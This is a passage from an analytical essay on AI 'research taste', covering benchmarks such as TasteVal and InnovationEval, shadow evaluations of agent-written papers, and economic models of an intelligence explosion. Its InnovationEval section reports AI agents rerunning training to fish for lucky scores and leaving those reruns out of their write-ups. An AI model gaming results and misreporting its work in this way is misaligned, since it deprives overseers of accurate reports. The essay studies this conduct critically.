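The benchmark's tasks are much smaller than the projects on which large developers spend most of their compute. Each task fits on one H100, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A Researcher can therefore correct a bad choice within hours, while a mistake in a large training run may not show up for weeks. Better judgment could be worth more in large runs because each mistake wastes more compute, but models may judge large experiments less accurately because they have fewer results to learn from.

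The multiplier also applies only to serial compute. Opus 5.5 used each result to plan the next experiment, about 24 times per run. A developer that runs many experiments at once would probably gain less. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the serial one, but they did not measure it.

The human baseline is the best expert attempt at each task, from an average of three experts, whereas each model's figure averages all its runs. Opus 5.5's advantage over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than 2.3. But three people are too few to find the best researcher in a field, and an outstanding one might have beaten every model. The experts were also unfamiliar with this way of working. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiments per run, usually because the descriptions were incomplete, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejected experiments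 used no GPU time, but learning to write acceptable descriptions may have distracted the experts from the research.

TasteVal gives every Researcher its problem, so it doesn't measure skill at picking problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and felt strongly about these pairs, so the models did poorly even where human opinion was relatively clear.

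In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals took similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, both tests measure agreement with people, and a model's proposals could differ from researchers' choices because they address a good problem that the researchers missed. Checking this would require carrying out the proposals that people rejected.

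## What happens when success is hard to score?

Most of the savings from choosing experiments well come from problems where a program or an instrument can score each result quickly. Hiding the scoring rule in TasteVal, for example, cut Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier by about half. Much research has no such score. It may take months to find out whether a new explanation of a model's behavior is right, and experts may still disagree afterwards.

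Slow scoring mainly hurts teams that use each result to choose the next experiment. If each result takes a month, the ten-run search for one bad code change among 1,000 takes ten months, while a team that tests every version at once has its answer in one month.

Unreliable scores reduce the benefit of running more experiments. Suppose a team tests random ideas and adopts the one with the highest measured score. The table shows how good that idea really is, on average, in the model of random ideas.

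| Correlation of the score with true quality | Winner of 100 runs | Winner of 1,000 runs | Perfectly scored runs that would match the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 130 |
| 0.71 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 2 |

The third row roughly corresponds to peer review. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, half of the variation in scores was subjective, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* If the other half reflects true quality, the correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is 0.71.

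Selection also gets worse if it depends on the same scores. In an earlier example, a team studied its first 50 results and raised its predictor's correlation from 0.1 to 0.5. If those results are mostly noise, the correlation will stay near 0.1. But judgment from other sources, such as theory or experience with other problems, becomes more valuable. Suppose the score and the predictor each have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and their errors are unrelated. If a team picks the best of ten proposals before each of 100 runs, it ends up with an idea of quality 1.84. Random testing would need about 5,000 runs to match that, so the compute multiplier is 50, compared with 5.7 when the scores are perfect.

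### The winner's curse

The best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one, so it looks better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If a team runs a useless method 50 times and the results differ only by noise, the best run will look about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. With 500 runs, it will look about 3.0 standard deviations better, so a team with enough compute for more runs will get a more impressive false result.

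The number of false discoveries also grows with the number of experiments. Suppose a team counts any result more than two standard deviations above a well-measured baseline as a discovery. A useless change will pass this test 2.3% of the time. If the team tries 50 useless changes, it will make 1.1 false discoveries on average, with a 68% chance of at least one. If it tries 500, it will make about 11 on average.

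If an automated loop keeps every edit that beats its best score so far, it will keep three or four of 50 useless edits, most of them early on. Its score will rise quickly and then level off, just as it would if real improvements were getting harder to find.

Repeating the winning run prevents most false discoveries. If the team trains the best of its 50 models four more times, with new random seeds and fresh test data, the average of the four results has half the standard deviation of a single run. A useless method will then beat the baseline by two of these smaller standard deviations only 2.3% of the time. The four extra runs use 8% more compute and cut the team's chance of a false discovery from 68% to about 2%. The repeats need fresh test data as well as new seeds because the original test questions may have happened to suit the winner.

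### Rediscovering a training method

In an October 2026 test called InnovationEval, two AI agents used repeated runs to exploit noise rather than measure it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked the agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as in a TasteVal run. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

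Fable 5's method produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

When the agents struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training, which gave an ineffective method more chances at a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A careful researcher would also have repeated the runs, but would have averaged them and learned that the method did little. The agents' mistake was in how they read and reported the results. Their transcripts show that both knew the reruns would falsely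 inflate their scores, although Owen and Bye say it's unclear how much of the behavior was intentional cheating rather than confusion.

This behavior also limits what an organization gains from running more agents. If any claimed improvement might be a lucky rerun, someone has to check every claim, and each additional agent produces more of them.

The agents struggled with more than coming up with the idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper during training and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, and the change it presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original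 result.

Fable 5.1's attempt shows how poor execution can lead to poor selection. SDPO works, so the disappointing results probably came from a flaw in the implementation or the settings. An agent that can't tell a bad idea from a badly implemented one will discard good ideas, even if it chose well which ideas to try.

### Research questions without a score

Agents in InnovationEval had a numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues studied questions without one, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then grade its work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

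They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in the first, which they call Personas, is whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The question in the second is how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for GPU experiments.

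| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Share of the $3,000 used | just over a third | about 40% |

Before the test, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents did nearly all of the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses also impressed the graders and resembled the graders' own early approaches.

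The agents ran into trouble when they had to decide how to test those hypotheses. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and never changed direction after that. Both agents relied mainly on small or artificial datasets, so their early tests could easily have missed a good idea.

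Noisy scores can lead an agent to reject good ideas, which is the reverse of the winner's curse. Suppose an idea improves the score by one standard deviation of the noise in a single run, and the agent accepts only results at least two standard deviations above a well-measured baseline. After one run, the agent will wrongly reject the idea 84% of the time. If it has six such ideas and runs each once, it will reject all six 35% of the time. Averaging nine runs per idea cuts the noise to a third. If the agent sets its threshold at two standard deviations of that smaller noise, the chance of rejecting all six falls to about 1 in 60,000.

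The TabPFN agent also misinterpreted its results. After its own attempts failed, it concluded that no detector could gain an advantage from the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five recurring failures: judging poorly what makes research publishable, responding uncreatively to design flaws, not abandoning dead ends, keeping poor track of resources, and drifting from instructions. The unused budget is evidence that more compute would not have helped much. The agents could check their spending at any time and had been encouraged to use the rest, yet one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

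That reviewer was another AI agent, which saw only the finished paper. It did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds, so its verdicts gave no information about which revisions helped. Its written comments did include most of the flaws that the human graders later considered serious, but mixed in with many minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running the new experiments they needed. Both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewer could have recognized a good one.

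Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. This agent used its entire $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and began a larger test of one candidate only when little was left. It found a real dataset to work with, but most of the other failures recurred. An agent that spends too little and one that spends everything too early are both choosing experiments badly, because neither properly tests its most promising idea.

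### Work that calls for judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness across a broader set of models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that are harder to score for a November 2026 update.

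The models did worse than people on these tasks. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test takes skill at both picking a problem and choosing experiments, so the test-design result can't show which skill the models lacked.

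When no score is given, an agent also has to decide what to measure. In June, METR (2026) watched Claude Mythos 5 work on an open-ended research task and make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agent that picks a poor measure can choose every experiment well by that measure and still learn little about the research question.

The way developers train models explains part of this weakness. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and this is easiest when a program can check them. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Without a score, it is therefore harder to search for solutions to a research problem and to train a model to do the searching.

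### Choosing the question

People supplied the questions in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, so neither tested skill at picking problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested that skill in political science, separately from study design. In their test, 19 models each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Human and AI graders, who weren't told which was which, compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist.

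GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released in 2026 designed better studies than Snyder. The comparison may overstate the models' skill, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and methods have improved since. But even the newest models mostly proposed less valuable questions than Snyder did.

But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were valuable. If graders' opinions are nearly unrelated, a model can't learn much from them, and generating more questions won't help anyone find a better one. Some of the apparent weakness at picking problems may therefore come from the lack of an agreed standard.

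### Objections to these tests

InnovationEval covers one training method, and the shadow evaluations cover two NeurIPS papers. Both compare agents with finished human work instead of with people who had the same budget. Researchers who try to invent a training method often fail too, and conferences mostly publish the successes, so matching SDPO is a harder test than matching a typical human attempt. The two NeurIPS papers also took months of work and far more GPU-hours than the agents used. However, the researchers who wrote them mainly criticized the agents' choice of experiments and reasoning, which more hours would not have fixed.

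The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers who ran the test are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. They disclose this and have published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

The software around the model may have caused some of the failures. A bug in OpenClaw, the program that ran the agents, forced 14 restarts in one project and five in the other, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argued in a reply that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend on this software as well as on the model. The repeat in Codex makes the software a less likely explanation for the main result, although the researchers spent less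 time adapting Codex. After earlier trials, they had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run, the kind of mistake the improvements were meant to prevent.

Newer models have surpassed all the ones that failed without knowing the answer. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly less compute-efficient than the best experts, while Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its result in InnovationEval. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests for the organization, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Progress on such tasks is hard to extrapolate because METR has only a few of them. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable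 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

AI developers may not need much open-ended research to make fast progress. Kapoor and Narayanan expect work on narrow, checkable tasks to bring gains in areas such as efficiency, but not explosive progress in every area. In their paper with Kirgis, they concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. In another report, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI systems' own contributions to research. Models can evidently speed up a laboratory's work despite weak judgment on open-ended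 questions, presumably because much of the laboratory's work can be scored.

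## With compute fixed, how much can selection speed up progress?

A compute multiplier measured on one series of experiments does not tell us how much faster a whole laboratory would go, because progress also depends on coding, analysis and new ideas. Economists combine such inputs in a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. The one they usually apply to AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution:

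Y = [α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experimental compute, and L is cognitive labor, the thinking that people and AI systems do. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labor, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 0 and the weights are equal, 100 times as much labor makes progress 10 times as fast with compute fixed, and adding more labor can raise the pace without limit. If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits the pace no matter how much labor is added. Economists often report σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

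### The ceiling on labor alone

Suppose the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. With ten times as much labor, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.63, while the compute term stays at 1. Their average is 0.815, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace 2.8 times today's. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's.

If better selection acts as 2.3 times as much compute, which was Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier in TasteVal, the ceiling rises in proportion, to about 74. With labor unchanged, though, the pace increases only by a factor of about 1.5.

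| Cognitive labor | Pace with today's selection | Pace with selection worth 2.3 times the compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 74 | 2.3 |

Better selection is therefore worth most to a laboratory that already has plenty of labor, because compute is then what holds it back.

Most of the debate is about ρ, which greatly affects the ceiling but barely affects what a laboratory would gain from better selection today.

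| ρ | σ | Ceiling | Ceiling with better selection | Pace now with better selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.39 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 13 | 1.47 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 74 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None | 1.52 |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | None | None | 1.60 |

The weights matter more for the immediate gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute's weight is two thirds instead of half, the same improvement in selection multiplies today's pace by 1.7. But with ρ at −0.2, the ceiling on the speedup from labor alone falls from 32 times to 7.6 times.

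### Is better selection really extra compute?

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste so that doubling it "has the same effect as doubling the physical compute available". That is true by definition for their tasks, where a single researcher runs one experiment at a time. In a laboratory, people and AI systems choose the experiments, so better selection could equally well count as better labor. With equal weights, 2.3 times as much labor also multiplies today's pace by about 1.5, but it leaves the ceiling at 32. The long-run forecast therefore depends on whether selection counts as compute or labor, which would be hard to determine from an experiment at today's scale.

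Using a higher ρ and also multiplying K by 2.3 could count the same benefit twice. Whitfill and Wu give careful selection of experiments as one of the main reasons labor might be able to replace compute. If so, a higher ρ already includes some of the effect of selection.

The 2.3 multiplier is also unlikely to stay fixed as labor grows. Unlimited labor would allow unlimited thought about which experiment to run, which should raise the multiplier until almost no run is wasted. But a large laboratory that runs many experiments at once may start from a lower multiplier than the one TasteVal measured.

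### What companies' hiring and spending reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly toward compute. For a tenfold fall in compute's relative price, a σ of 2.58 implies about 380 times as much compute per researcher, while a σ of 0.83 implies about seven times as much.

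They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using total research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, a laboratory with enough labor could keep speeding up its research even if its compute stayed fixed.

But companies have also been training larger and larger models, so an experiment of a given size relative to the largest run takes more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate in which the input is the number of experiments near the largest scale:

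E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x is how many more experiments a company can run because it can extrapolate from smaller ones. Although compute became cheaper, a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. This time, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labor and experiments would work only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

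The data are not good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI made a very different estimate for the same company and year, with only a tenth of research and development compute going to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would change the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. That would most affect the second estimate, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The staff figures also include employees who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

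A constant x affects neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for runaway progress. But x rises if AI systems get better at extrapolating, and the company then gets more useful experiments from the same chips. Better selection and better proxy experiments would then matter most in the pessimistic case, where σ is near zero, because nothing else can raise the pace once labor is plentiful.

How much selection can speed up progress probably depends on the kind of idea being tested, since small tests greatly understate the value of changes like the Transformer. A lab may therefore need few large runs for routine improvements but still need large runs for the rare changes that matter most.

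Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure σ directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But asking about a doubling may not be enough. With equal weights, doubling the researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 1.33 if ρ is −1 and by 1.47 if ρ is 0.61, a difference few managers could judge. With ten times as many researchers, the multipliers would be 1.8 and 4.6.

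### The argument over compute bottlenecks

In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ also strongly affects whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone would set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether the extra AI researchers that each improvement makes possible outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Ege Erdil and two coauthors studied that question in 2024 and found that it was possible, though the evidence was mixed.

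Researchers at Epoch AI, where Erdil then worked, argued in 2025 that bottlenecks would probably stop an explosion early. They conceded that nobody had a good estimate of how well labor replaces compute in AI research, but noted that elsewhere in the economy inputs often replace each other poorly. In US manufacturing, for example, one study estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital at 0.7. They argued that an elasticity this low would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and with equal weights the pace can reach at most about six times today's.

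Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect, over a year or so, of hiring more workers. Over longer periods, companies reorganize around whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganize a laboratory in weeks.

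His objection most relevant to selection is that these estimates account for extra workers but not better ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. At a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labor could not speed up progress that much. Either the researchers guessed too high, or ρ is closer to zero, or better researchers also get more out of each experiment, which would make them equivalent to extra compute as well as extra labor. Eight guesses are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they are a reason to think that a formula based only on the number of workers may set the ceiling too low.

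Davidson adds that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only experiments near the largest scale matter, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson doubts this because algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though such experiments have become rarer, as training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips.

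Another problem, raised by a reader in the comments, is that the formula treats both inputs alike, so too little labor should also cap what compute can do. Over 13 years, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and labor by three or four. If ρ were as low as −0.4, labor should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a falling share of their money on compute as it became cheaper. Instead, they have spent heavily on it. Davidson accepted this as good evidence against a low ρ when the input is total compute. He thought it was much weaker evidence when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

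Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not stop an explosion in its early stages. The formula supports the second conclusion less strongly than this suggests, because the pace of progress varies widely within that range. With 1,000 times as much labor, progress is 32 times as fast as today if ρ is 0, but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. With 100,000 times as much labor, it is 316 and 20 times as fast, respectively. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software) within a year, without new hardware.

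Progress may also be limited by how many experiments a laboratory can run one after another, which extra chips do little to increase. Davidson doubts that this limit would prevent a tenfold speedup, but thinks it would have some effect. Better selection would help because the laboratory would need fewer experiments in sequence.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Selection has a larger effect in the AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, than in the worked example. The model calculates research effort as research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. At any given supply of labor, a laboratory with 2.3 times the taste therefore has 2.3 times the research effort, compared with 1.5 times the pace under the production function with equal weights.

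Software efficiency S then improves as follows:

rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

If β is positive, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. But better software also makes AI systems more capable, which improves their taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. With chips and throughput fixed, each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before it.

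Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If m is 1.2, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than four years, so progress would reach physical limits before that. If m is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months. The project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, because better taste alone is enough to cause it. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* makes the same argument in words and adds that a system with enough taste might infer its next design entirely from experiments others had already done.

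Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast AI taste improves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published separate forecasts, each with their own parameters. Early results from P-Zero Research, the group behind TasteVal, had led Lifland to raise his median for the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Halstead used 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 3.

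The August version also added the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from a better training method. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Better selection can help researchers find a good method sooner, but it doesn't shorten the training run that follows.

### How TasteVal changes the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into Kokotajlo's version of the model. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points. If ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, its recent pace, taste would double roughly every six months at Kokotajlo's rate and every four months at TasteVal's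 recent rate.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and do not offer it as a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend, which covers less than a year, will continue. Their 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the measurements favor a faster rate than the 8 points Kokotajlo had assumed before, but don't rule out his figure. The trend could also slow if useful combinations of known methods run low, since no model invented a new method in TasteVal.

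The extrapolation also assumes that taste improves as fast per ECI point in a frontier laboratory as it does on small tasks with clear scores. The versions of TasteVal with hidden scoring rules partly test this assumption. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier rose eightfold when the models could see their scores and about 9.5-fold when they couldn't. Hiding the scores roughly halved the multiplier but did not slow its growth. If messy problems generally have the same effect, they would delay the trend by one doubling, or about four months, without changing its slope. But this comparison uses two models and four tasks, and nobody has made a similar one for experiments on thousands of chips.

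The weakest assumption seems to be that the skills TasteVal leaves out, above all the ability to pick problems, improve as fast as the ones it measures, because models still agree with experienced researchers about which proposals are best less often than the researchers agree with each other. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and skill at picking problems. If skill at picking problems improves half as fast as experimental taste, overall taste doubles every 6.1 ECI points. If it does not improve at all, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed.

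Both the 51% and the 88% depend on Kokotajlo's other parameters, and he has been the most bullish of the forecasters. With Lifland's parameters, an earlier version of the model produced a taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations. The rise from 51% to 88% is better evidence of how sensitive the model is to taste than of how likely a singularity is.

### The November revision

Three months after the August update, the forecasters decided that their model's forecasts had been too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had accelerated to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

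All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on, with no human researchers, than on the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. When the forecasters kept only simulations of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, because the simulations then had to match a slower rate of improvement.

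The share of the speedup that comes from better selection is unknown. In the worked example with ρ at −0.2, making progress 1.7 times as fast requires 3.1 times as much labor if selection stays the same, but only 1.3 times as much if better selection has the same effect as 2.3 times the compute. A laboratory whose AI systems write code very quickly could therefore speed up as much as one whose AI systems choose experiments very well. Making employees 1.7 times as productive would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

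In most simulations that match the speedup, AI systems had the taste of a median researcher in September. TasteVal found that the best model had already surpassed its best expert. This gap could mean that measuring taste on small tasks overstates how much it helps a laboratory, or that other bottlenecks are stronger than the simulations assume. Lifland and colleagues offer several explanations for their earlier miss but reach no firm conclusion.

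### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for ρ. They ask whether an improvement in AI would speed up research enough to pay for the next improvement, with compute and human labor held fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the rise in ECI for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency. The estimate of c is 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

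They set r to 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling each year. Progress then sustains itself if u is at least 1/6.5, or 0.154. At that value, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points double research effort, and the doubled effort is just enough to maintain the rate of progress.

To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. If that were true and AI had not helped at all at the start, research effort would have risen by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining, although u seems to be rising.

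That conclusion depends heavily on r. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, and r is lower when the same progress takes more effort. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

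Fixed compute could also break the loop in ways that better selection can't fix. Many of the most valuable algorithms help mainly at large scale, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips might find better algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because compute was growing, and that they might find other kinds if it stopped growing. Progress could also become uneven. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a laboratory's training compute, and AI can choose good experiments for only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the other would still need its half, so the overall gain could not exceed a factor of two.

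*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an intelligence explosion that requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and to increase the work done per chip by enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, which place no limit on experiments. The second condition is usually harder to meet. It fails if the return is below 1, and the estimated return is 1.07. Adding a shortage of experimental compute to the model could only lower the 49%.

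### Adding selection to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn have added it to their condition. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points, each point raises effective experimental compute by ln 2/4.6, or 0.151. That is only just below the threshold of 0.154. But it applies only to the part of research spending that goes to experiments. For the part that goes to running AI researchers, each point adds γ, which measures how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. If γ is 0.2, a gain of one ECI point is worth about a fifth more copies. The total is:

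u = γ × share spent on AI researchers + 0.151 × share spent on experiments

Cunningham and colleagues estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3. The table shows the value it must reach for progress to sustain itself.

| Human researchers | Experiments | AI researchers | γ needed with improving selection | γ needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.54 |
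| 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 | 0.46 |

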